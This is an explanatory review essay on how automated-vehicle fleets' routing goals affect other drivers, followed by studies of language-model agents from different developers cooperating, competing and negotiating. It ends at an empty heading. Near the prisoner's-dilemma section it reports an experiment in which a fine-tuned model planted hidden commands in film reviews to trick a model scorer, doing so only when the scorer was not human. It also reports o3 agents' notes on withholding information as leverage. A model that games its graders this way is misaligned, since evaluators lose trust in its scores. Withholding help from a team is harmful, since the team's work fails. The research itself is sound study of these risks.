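Real drivers do not equalize travel times so neatly, because some like the riverside road and others never try it. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) included such preferences in a simulation in *Social impact of CAVs*. They belong to a group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków that has produced much of the recent work on this question.

The model has 1,000 drivers and two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and route B takes 15, but A has less capacity. Each simulated human has fixed personal preferences, typically worth several minutes, and updates an estimate of a route's travel time after each trip on it. After 200 days, the researchers replace some of the humans with automated vehicles that drive exactly like them but follow routes chosen by one operator. Each day, the operator predicts perfectly how many humans will take each route.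 The researchers then compare travel times on days 301 to 400 with those on days 101 to 200.

A selfish fleet with a small share of the traffic shortened its own trips and lengthened everyone else's. Solving the model's equations for a steady state shows why. Without a fleet, about two thirds of the drivers take road A, and their trips take about 14 minutes, compared with almost 18 on road B. A stays faster because enough people prefer B even though it is slower. If a selfish fleet replaces 100 of the drivers, all its cars take A. They save about 55 seconds compared with the average trip before, and the remaining humans lose about 15 seconds on average. The operator does this without wishing to harm anyone, because its cars use up the spare room that other people's habits had left on A.

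In the simulation, the effect reversed when the fleet made up around 25% of traffic. A large selfish fleet slows itself down if too many of its cars take A, so the operator sends some along B. Both groups then had shorter trips than before, and the humans gained more than the fleet.

The 25% threshold depends on what the human drivers care about and how heavy the traffic is. When the simulated humans cared almost only about travel time, even a selfish fleet tended to help both groups, as it briefly does in the example with 100 cars. In light traffic, the humans lost more as the fleet's share grew. In very heavy traffic, joining the fleet made little difference to a driver because both routes were full.

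Jamróz and colleagues expect stronger effects in real cities, where a fleet can choose among many more routes and people are less consistent. But real operators cannot predict everyone's choices perfectly. *URB* (2025), a set of routing tests on 29 real-world traffic networks, found that current methods for training many vehicles together work poorly at this scale. An operator may therefore miss many of the opportunities a larger network offers.

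### Winners and losers in one small town

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic road network, that of Csömör, Hungary. The researchers simulated 1,200 drivers travelling within one hour between two origins and two destinations, with three possible routes for each pair. The humans first had 1,000 simulated days to learn the roads. The researchers then replaced 377 of them, or 31%, with automated vehicles that learned by trial and error. Only these vehicles learned for the next 3,000 days, and then the humans also adapted for another 2,000.

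The table shows how much average travel time changed between the end of the human-only period and the end of the simulation. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| what each automated vehicle learned to do | automated vehicles | humans | all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **shorten its own trip (selfish)** | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| **shorten its own trip and everyone's (social)** | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
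| **shorten its own trip, lengthen humans' (competitive)** | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| **shorten everyone's trips ("altruistic")** | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| **lengthen humans' trips (malicious)** | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish vehicles made traffic slightly faster overall but slightly slower for humans. On a ten-minute trip, 0.7% is about four seconds.

These results are limited evidence about fleet routing because no operator coordinated the vehicles. Each one learned separately and could not communicate with the others. That may be why the selfish, social and competitive vehicles had almost the same effect, since a single car's route barely changes anyone else's average travel time. It may also explain why the "altruistic" vehicles failed to learn their task, which was to shorten everyone's trips, and instead made traffic 7% slower. Someone who knew only the goal an operator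 had given its vehicles could therefore badly misjudge their effect.

The effect on human drivers also depended on where they started and where they were going. Some had longer trips, some noticed no change, and some arrived sooner. For one pair of places, the self-serving vehicles crowded onto the best routes and slightly more humans used the worst one, which takes 3.2 minutes on empty roads, compared with 1.4 for the fastest. The malicious vehicles used that long route more than the others did, probably because it has priority at a junction near the destination, so cars on it hold up everyone who has to give way. A city that looked only at average travel times would miss these differences, so it should compare journeys between the same places before and after a fleet arrives.

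### Winning customers by being unpredictable

An operator may care more about how many customers it has than about how fast they travel. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) studied this goal mathematically in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*. Each driver in their model owns a car and can choose each day whether to put it in the fleet or pick the route themselves. If nobody disliked being driven, the operator could win everyone over by copying the routes that human drivers would have chosen, but problems arise when some people prefer to drive.

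In the paper's main example, two identical routes each take 20 minutes when empty and 40 when every car uses the same one (the paper uses abstract units). A minute in an automated car feels like 0.7 minutes of driving to 90% of drivers and 1.3 minutes to the other 10%. If traffic splits evenly, both routes take 30 minutes. That would feel like 39 minutes in the fleet to the reluctant 10%, so they drive themselves. No fixed routing can persuade them to join, because they can always take the fastest route on their own.

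Suppose instead that the operator tosses a coin every morning to decide which route gets 90% of the cars and which gets 10%. The crowded route takes 38 minutes and the quiet one 22. The operator always puts the reluctant drivers on the quiet route, where 22 minutes feel like 28.6, and the keen ones on the crowded route, where 38 minutes feel like 26.6. Anyone who left the fleet would have to guess which route will be quiet and would average 30 minutes, so nobody leaves.

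The operator now has the whole market, but the average trip takes 36.4 minutes, 21% longer than with an even split. It could still keep the reluctant drivers with a milder imbalance, with about 15% of the cars on the quiet route. The average trip would then be 16% longer than with an even split.

Independent drivers would also find it hard to plan. If being a minute late is twice as bad for them as being a minute early, they should allow 38 minutes every day, which would make them 16 minutes early on half of days. If ordinary jams slowed one day in ten, they would do better to allow only 22 minutes and occasionally be late. Allowing 38 minutes is better only if more than a third of days are slow.

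The result depends on strong assumptions. There is one operator, and it knows how each driver feels about automated cars. All trips have the same start and destination, and the routes between them never meet. The market is mature, so drivers can join or leave the fleet with almost no effort.

The weakest assumption is that independent drivers can't find out which route is crowded before they set off. If an app showed them, someone who left the fleet could drive to work in 22 minutes, which is faster than either group's trip if they stay. So many people would then leave that the scheme would collapse. It could work only where jams form too quickly for people to learn of them from live traffic reports.

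A taxi operator would also have less reason to try this than the operator in the model, whose customers own their cars. A taxi that spends 21% longer on each trip carries fewer passengers a day.

### Two competing operators

Competition between operators does not necessarily help other drivers. In the example with 100 cars, suppose two selfish operators control 20 cars each, instead of one controlling all 40, and the humans are still split 40 to 20. Together the operators send 22 cars along A instead of 20, because each ignores the delay it causes the other. The humans' average travel time rises from 22.7 to 22.9 minutes. With more and smaller operators, the result approaches user equilibrium.

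Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated two operators competing for customers over 300 days, with 200 drivers and two identical routes. Each driver had a general attitude to automated cars and a preference between the two fleets. The operators promised travel times every day, and drivers trusted an operator less if their trips took longer than promised. The researchers compared steady routing with two methods that randomly changed which route was crowded.

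With only one operator, random routing won more customers than steady routing. With two, it did slightly better against a steady competitor, but not necessarily against one that also randomised. The 2026 paper concludes that an operator cannot stick to steady routing once its competitor randomises. That would push both towards a method that makes travel times longer and less predictable for everyone. If the operators agreed to randomise to put people off driving themselves, it would be collusion.

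With the random methods, the operator also won more customers in the long run by overpromising, claiming that trips would take half the best travel time the roads could provide. With steady routing, a smaller exaggeration helped only temporarily. This may reflect the simulated drivers more than real ones, who can check how long a trip took.

In this model the city pays the operators, so it can change their incentives. Jamróz and colleagues propose paying each one according to

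(1 − μ) × market share + μ × (best possible average time ÷ actual average time).

The averages cover all traffic, including competitors and independent drivers. In the simulations, steady routing became competitive at a μ of about 0.5. In the example with 10% reluctant drivers, a μ of 0.42 would be enough to make even the milder imbalance unprofitable. But a city has no such payment to adjust when an operator earns its money from fares. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) models ride-hailing companies of this kind, which run both automated and human-driven cars and each maximise their own profit.

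### Detecting a fleet from traffic counts

Unlike robotaxis, privately owned cars that follow one operator's instructions look like any other cars. Jamróz and Kucharski proved that a city can still work out which routes such a fleet uses from the total number of vehicles on each route, under three conditions. The city must know the fleet's size and goal, travel times must rise with traffic, and the operator must give more weight to its own cars' travel time than to other people's (λ_fleet > λ_human).

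In the example with 100 cars, suppose the city counts 60 vehicles on A and knows that 40 of the 100 belong to a selfish fleet. If h human drivers take A, the fleet does best by sending f = 40 − h/2 of its cars there. Since f + h = 60, f must be 20.

The calculation fails for a social fleet because its operator brings the total on each route to 50 cars, whatever the human drivers do. A count of 50 on A could mean 10 fleet cars and 40 human drivers, or 40 fleet cars and 10 human drivers. Altruistic fleets can be just as hard to trace, but Jamróz and Kucharski consider this less of a problem, since a city has less need to detect a fleet that helps other drivers.

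The method cannot detect an undeclared fleet, because the city has to supply the fleet's size and goal. It doesn't identify individual cars, and it has not yet been worked out for several fleets. It also assumes that the operator optimises one day at a time after predicting what human drivers will do. An operator that randomised its routes to win customers would violate that assumption, although the resulting wild swings in travel times would be suspicious.

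When the fleet's cars are visible, a city can use their routes to estimate the operator's goal. In the example, with the humans split 40 to 20, a selfish operator would send 20 of its cars along A, a social one 10 and a competitive one 30. The split would suggest the operator's goal but not prove it, because an operator might also favour A if more of its passengers lived along it. Requiring operators to hand over their routing records would be simpler and more reliable.

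### Checking the simulations against real traffic

Robotaxi fleets are probably still too small to show how central routing affects other drivers. According to the 2026 paper on competing operators, the share of automated vehicles in cities such as Los Angeles and Beijing is too low to affect routing significantly. In November 2026 the Texas register listed about 2,800 Waymos and Teslas statewide, a far smaller share of traffic than the 31% in the Csömör simulation.

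Navigation apps are a better place to look, because they already advise large numbers of drivers. Jamróz and Kucharski count the users of a service such as Google Maps as a possible coordinated fleet, since many follow its directions unconditionally and its inner workings are secret. But an app that gives each user the quickest route moves traffic towards user equilibrium rather than coordinating users for a common goal. It may even protect people from a selfish fleet by filling the spare room on the faster road.

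Navigation apps can still harm people whom these simulations leave out. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 residential streets to through traffic at rush hour because apps were sending commuters along them. Residents complained about traffic outside their homes, which an average of drivers' travel times would not show.

In a direct test, an operator would choose between two routing methods at random each day while the city measured other drivers' travel times. If the average travel time on a road varies by 5% from day to day, a 21% increase would be obvious within a couple of weeks. But to reliably detect the 0.7% increase from the Csömör simulation, the city would need about 800 days of each method, or a test on many roads at once.

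## Testing language-model agents from different developers together

Anyone with accounts at two AI companies can run their models together, which outsiders cannot do with two robotaxi companies' driving software. Researchers have therefore already run cross-play tests of language-model agents. The test most like traffic is a small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, in which two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle.

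The researchers made two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. They trained one version on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. In each run, an emergency vehicle came up from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each version of GPT-3.5 then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or holding its speed. A run failed if the two choices blocked the emergency vehicle's path.

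The two versions failed in 31 of 40 runs, while untuned copies of GPT-3.5 failed in only 2 of 40. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how many of the failures were caused by the clash of rules. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things its training examples didn't cover, so the tuned models might have blocked the road even when both followed the same rule. Checking this would require running two American versions together and two Indian versions together, and the researchers report no such runs. The clash would explain nearly all the failures if same-rule pairs failed in 5% of runs, but only about a third if they failed in 50%.

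The researchers also created the conflict deliberately, using two versions of one company's model. The experiment shows that language models can follow incompatible conventions when they interact, but not that models from different developers, such as OpenAI and Google, actually do. The models also had no step in which they could agree on a side. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can often solve such problems by talking, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. They call the experiment simple, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

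### Conventions that nobody programmed

Language models can also develop conventions by themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each pick a name from the same list. Both agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent meetings, yet groups of two dozen or more settled on a shared name. Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them. A large enough minority that always used a different name could get everyone else to switch to it.

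Each group consisted of copies of one model, so these results come from self-play. They still suggest how agents from different developers could clash without anyone planning it. Two companies' agents could each settle on a different convention among themselves and then meet, like the cars that pull right and the cars that pull left. The result about minorities suggests that the clash might not last, since one side could convert the other over many meetings, which isn't possible for cars that meet only once in a narrow street.

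### Playing Hanabi with a stranger

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team has a limited number of hints. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, which only works if their teammates intended the extra meaning. Earlier programs that learned the game by trial and error scored about 24 in two-player games with copies of themselves, but did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

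Language models seem to cope better with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. In their one mixed test, they put a single Grok 3 Mini, made by xAI, into teams with one to four copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams made up entirely of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams made up entirely of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between.

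There is no sign that mixing models lowered these teams' scores. Ramesh and colleagues report that scores rose by about 1.7 points when the stronger model played only a fifth of the turns, which is more than a fifth of the gap between the two models' self-play averages (0.7 points). This comparison is rough because the gap may be different in five-player teams. A likely reason mixing did no harm is that both models learned from human writing, including writing about Hanabi, so they interpret hints in much the same way. The earlier programs learned only by playing with copies of themselves.

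Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models. Other pairs might clash more, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini, which nobody put in one team. Given the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until its team had lost two lives and then played safe, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing lives.

The gap between the models also depended on the instructions. In the version of the game that the mixed teams played, each player had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew about their cards. When the game software supplied these deductions instead, o4-mini's average score rose by about 3.7 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 2.1, which narrowed the gap between them from 3.6 points to about 2. A comparison of the two developers based only on the harder version would have overestimated how much they differ in the easier one.

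In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of strong and weak models on mathematics problems, short programs and delivery routes. On some tasks, a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak models. The researchers think this happened because the strong model wrote long chains of reasoning, which the weak model ignored, oversimplified or misread. In Hanabi, a strong player can't share long reasoning because the rules limit it to short hints.

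This failure comes from a gap in ability between the models, so a large and a small model from the same developer could fail the same way. A buyer who wants to avoid it would do better to check that the two models can follow each other's messages than to buy both from one developer.

### Copies that don't help one another

When a mixed team does badly, the mixture may not be the cause. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten copies of one model on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping, and many of the groups still failed.

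The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among the ten agents. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for pieces and send them for free, and a sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, although sending a piece did not increase the sender's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks over 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed and answering every request.

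To find out why groups fell short, the researchers also automated half of the exchange. In one version, software sent all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| ten copies of | normal game | requests automated | answers automated |
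|---|---|---|---|
| **o3 (OpenAI)** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini (OpenAI)** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini (OpenAI)** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI)** | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google)** | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic)** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek)** | 46 | 71 | 76 |

The o3 agents reached 95% when software answered for them, so they could do the work. Their problem was sending information to others. Each agent wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain for. Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

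Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's failures to a lack of cooperation, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received. Its output dropped from 50% to 17% only when software began sending requests on its behalf, so the agents may have struggled to handle so many messages.

Every agent in a group ran the same model with the same instructions, so incompatibility between different developers' models can't explain any of these results. If someone had mixed o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and seen output collapse, they would naturally have concluded that the two were incompatible, even though o3 agents would have had the same trouble with each other. The ten cars in Hungary raised the same problem.

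The rules of the game can also be used to estimate how much damage one uncooperative agent could do in a mixed group. Suppose that nine agents always help and the tenth never sends anything. Each new task given to one of the nine has about a 35% chance of needing something that only the tenth agent holds. An agent has two tasks at a time and gets a new one only by finishing an old one, so it would be stuck with any such task for the rest of the game. On average, each helpful agent would finish fewer than four tasks before both of its tasks were blocked or the game ended. The tenth would finish about 20, because the others answer its requests. The group would complete about 53 tasks instead of 204.

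A model's developer is a poor guide to whether the model will help. OpenAI's four models range from 6% to 50% in the normal game, and Google's two range from 31% to 79%. General ability is also a poor guide. The researchers found almost no correlation across the eight models between these results and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

Changing the instructions or the rewards could matter as much as changing the model. Adding a short procedure that told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks immediately raised GPT-5-mini's result from 39% to 77%. Giving the sender a bonus for each piece instead, worth a tenth as much as a finished task, raised o3's result from 17% to 49%. An operator whose agents fail to help another company's agents should try clearer instructions before replacing the model.

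### Cooperators among defectors

In Hanabi and the helping game, every agent had the same goal, so nobody gained by letting the others down. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for studying what happens when somebody does. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used, a player scores as follows:

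| | the other cooperates | the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **player defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting always scores more than cooperating in a single round, but cooperating can score more in total if the players will meet again. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the match ends after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates scores an average of 3/p, and one who always defects scores 5 + (1/p − 1). The two scores are equal when p is one half. Cooperating scores 30 and defecting 14 when the chance of ending is 10%, compared with 4 and 5.3 when it is 75%.

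Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten classic strategies, including tit for tat. Each tournament started with two copies of every player and had five phases. After each phase, players gained copies if they had scored above average and lost copies if they had scored below it. The models received identical prompts containing the payoffs and the chance that the match would end. The table shows four tournaments between the newer pair of models.

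| chance of ending | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 88% | 85% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| **10%, with random players added** | 87% | 84% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| **25%** | 87% | 77% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| **75%** | 96% | 2% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 16 |

OpenAI's model lost badly when matches were short. It kept cooperating although there was little chance that its opponents would reciprocate, and it had disappeared by the third phase. Google's model switched to defecting almost every time. In a sample of the models' stated reasons for their moves, Gemini's referred to the length of the match in 99% of cases under these conditions. GPT-4o mini's did so in three cases, though the sample included only ten.

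Gemini won, but by the end the only other survivors were eight copies of a strategy that also starts by defecting. The remaining players therefore scored 1 point a round, whereas cooperators would have scored 3. A strategy that does well by exploiting others can do poorly once they are gone, and a single meeting between two models would not reveal this.

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in every tournament, including those with an older pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is some evidence of a lasting difference in style between the two developers' models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly a year newer than GPT-4o mini, so part of the gap may come from a difference in ability. Payne and Alloui-Cros also left Gemini's randomness setting at its default while fixing OpenAI's, and they ran each tournament only once. Their formula for the number of copies squares each player's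 advantage, so luck in an early phase could have a large effect later. Differences in tools can't explain the gap, because the models had none.

A final tournament added a third developer, Anthropic. It began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a random player and a program that tried to guess its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and all three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

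Claude did better than GPT-4o mini even though it was more forgiving. After an opponent defected on it, Claude cooperated on the next move 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. So forgiveness alone doesn't make a model lose. The final order is weak evidence about the models, though. To keep the total constant, the tournament removed surplus copies from the lowest scorer first, so GPT-4o mini could have lost more than one copy because of a slightly lower score.

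These results don't show that one company's model singled out another's. The prompts gave only the opponent's past moves, so Gemini would have treated any steady cooperator the same way. In the swap test for cars, this would count as adapting to the partner's behaviour rather than responding to its make.

Another experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that a model can behave differently depending on whether it is dealing with a human or another model. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on texts that mentioned how hidden commands can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score out of 10. When the instructions said that another language model would score the reviews, about 4% of them included a command that tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000. None did when the instructions said that the scorer was human.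 Nobody had told the model to cheat in either case. The attempts quickly became more frequent with further training that rewarded high scores.

### Buyers and sellers

In a price negotiation, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, so it is easy to see who lost. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

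To measure what a weaker agent costs its user, the researchers compared seven pairings on 39 deals that all seven had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. The changes in the last column are calculated from the average payments they report.

| buyer | seller | average discount from retail price | average payment compared with R1 against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
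| **GPT-3.5** | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The side with the weaker model lost in every mixed pairing, and weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The 14.1% is a fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a fall in what the seller earns, so the loss of profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller 70% of the original price, a 14.1% price cut removes almost half the profit.

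Most of this difference seems to come from the models' ability rather than from which developer made them. The researchers also ran a tournament among six sizes of Qwen2.5, all from one developer, and larger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *Project Deal*, an Anthropic trial described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), had a similar result with real goods. Employees let Claude agents trade their personal belongings with no human taking part in the bargaining, and the more capable models sold for more and bought for less.

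Buyers also got smaller discounts when their instructions gave them a larger budget, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this is automatic, since a buyer with a small budget can only accept a low price. But some buyers told the seller their budget early on, despite instructions to avoid this, and the seller then raised the price to match. Some paid more than the retail price. A user could prevent this with any company's agent by giving it a lower limit than they can afford.

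Some models also broke their users' limits. As a buyer, Qwen2.5 7B went over budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, while most of the others did so in less than 3%. Qwen2.5 7B also sold below cost in about 8% of cases. These losses come from the agent's own mistakes, and a simple program that blocks any deal outside the user's limits would prevent them.

Other negotiations reached 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal, which the researchers called a deadlock. Deadlocks were most common with weak buyers on low budgets, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. Unlike two robotaxis that wait for each other, these agents kept negotiating without making progress, so a test that checked only for inactivity would miss these deadlocks.

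The agent that negotiates the best prices doesn't necessarily earn the most. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest negotiator as both buyer and seller, but it completed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. A user who chose an agent by its average price could therefore get one that too often fails to reach a deal.

A real market also has more than two participants. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which consumers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. Every model tested, regardless of developer, strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A seller's agent could exploit this by answering fast, which would harm businesses with slower agents and customers who accepted worse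 offers.

These negotiation tests don't cover current models, because the newest models that Zhu and colleagues paired came out in the first half of 2025. Larger tests are clearly practical, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions an international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. To isolate the developer's effect, testers would need to pair models of similar ability from different companies, give them the same prompts and tools, and compare each pair's results with those from two copies of each model.

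### Whether disturbances grow from agent to agent

The evidence that mixing language models causes instability is weak. There is good evidence that disturbances can grow along a chain of agents, but most of it comes from chains that use a single model or from results that don't separate mixed chains from single-model ones.

The closest parallel to a line of cars is the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Deliveries take time, so each player reacts late and tends to overreact. Small changes in what customers buy can then cause large swings in orders further up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for language models that manage stock, measures this effect as the variability of demand at one stage divided by the variability at the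 stage before, a ratio similar to a car's gain.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) ran three types of language-model agent in such a chain. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand, which gives a gain, the square root of that ratio, of about 2.6 to 5. Each of the sedans that Gunter and colleagues drove in a line had a gain of about 1.23. But a standard ordering formula, which tops up stock to a target level, also had a variance ratio of 6 to 7, or a gain of about 2.5, so much of the growth seems to come from the structure of the chain rather than from the language models.

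The models added to it by ordering in bursts. In one typical run, a retailer agent using a model called Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. It could have ordered about the average, 10.5 units, every time, since there was no fixed charge per order to save by ordering in batches. Every model still met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, so a test of customer service alone would have passed them all, even though suppliers further up the chain had to cope with the swings. *MANGO Arena* reports its results by model, so they don't show whether a chain of different models would do worse.

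Some of the variation comes from the agents rather than from customers. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that language-model agents can make different decisions from run to run even when demand and stock levels are the same. Similarly, the car in Germany kept speeding up and slowing down while following a car at constant speed. A tester should therefore measure how much an agent's orders vary under steady demand before working out how much it amplifies changes in demand.

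Another cause, also seen in human players, is that language-model agents don't fully count goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order again (*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, 2026). The paper also cites work in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. Talking may therefore help language models as radio messages help cars, though this doesn't show that it would work equally well between agents from different developers.

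Errors in text can build up as well. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the articles eight times in succession. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions correctly from the original articles but fewer than 60% from the eighth rewrite, losing on average about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. Some of the loss probably came from the prompts, which asked for changes such as a humorous tone or a version for teenagers.

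One model did all the rewriting, so this experiment doesn't test mixing either, but it would be easy to extend. Suppose a second model loses only 3% at each step. If the two models took turns and each lost its usual share, readers should still be able to answer about 67% of the questions after eight rewrites. A result well below that would mean each model handled the other's text worse than its own.

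Escalation between agents would be more worrying than errors in news articles. Hammond and colleagues describe a war game by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Each run used one model for all eight countries, so each model escalated against copies of itself. These runs can't show whether mixing models from different developers would increase escalation, because one model misread another's moves, or reduce it, because a model less prone to escalation didn't retaliate.

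## Deciding which traffic lessons apply to language-model agents

A traffic lesson applies to language-model agents only if they meet the conditions that make it true on the road. The biggest difference is that agents can talk. The robotaxis in Austin had no way to agree on which of them would reverse, but an agent can announce what it is about to do. It can also change strategy in the middle of an encounter, for example by offering to split a cost when a negotiation stalls, whereas cruise control keeps applying one formula. It may be able to find out which model it is dealing with. And a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which makes last week's test results doubtful. (Waymo can update its fleet quickly too, but a family car's cruise control may stay the same for years.)

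Agents also lack the inertia and the shared traffic code that constrain cars. A two-tonne car can't change its speed by 50 km/h in a tenth of a second, so its mass damps very quick swings in speed, however bad its software. But an ordering agent can raise its order from 10 units to 10,000 as easily as to 11. The traffic code settles many questions of priority between strangers. Contract law binds the companies that agents act for, but the agents themselves have no equivalent of the traffic code.

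### What agent protocols standardise

Communication helps only if both sides understand the messages the same way. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as a set of rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Two well-known protocols for language-model agents have different purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another.

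Both now belong to the same industry body. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), A2A standardises four things. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work, with a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". A message carries text, files or data, and an artifact is the task's output. The agent that hands over the work sees the card and the task's state, but not the other agent's model, plan or tools.

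Vehicle makers had to agree on the format of a message, its meaning and the response to it. Agent protocols have largely settled the format but not the meaning. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 protocols and found that most offer little help with clarifying a request or checking that both sides understood it. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, the protocol delivers a well-formed message but doesn't make the receiver ask which Springfield. The paper slightly overstates the gap, because an A2A agent can switch a task to "input required" and ask, though it must first notice that the request is ambiguous.

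The word "completed" could cause the same trouble as the "safe to merge" signal in the 2016 driving challenge. One hotel's agent might mark a booking as completed when it has put a room on hold, while another's might do so only when the guest has paid. A traveller's agent that is used to the second hotel might never pay the first and lose the room, even though every message had the correct format.

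The protocols standardise responses only in procedural matters. In A2A, for example, a message to a finished task must produce an error. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols and found none with a built-in way to vote, to record a minority view or to pass a disputed decision to a human. Companies could add these as extensions to A2A, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had. They may not all belong in a protocol, since two agents booking a hotel room don't need a vote. A rule for passing disputes to a human would be more useful, because agents could use it when they can't agree.

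### Amplification along a chain

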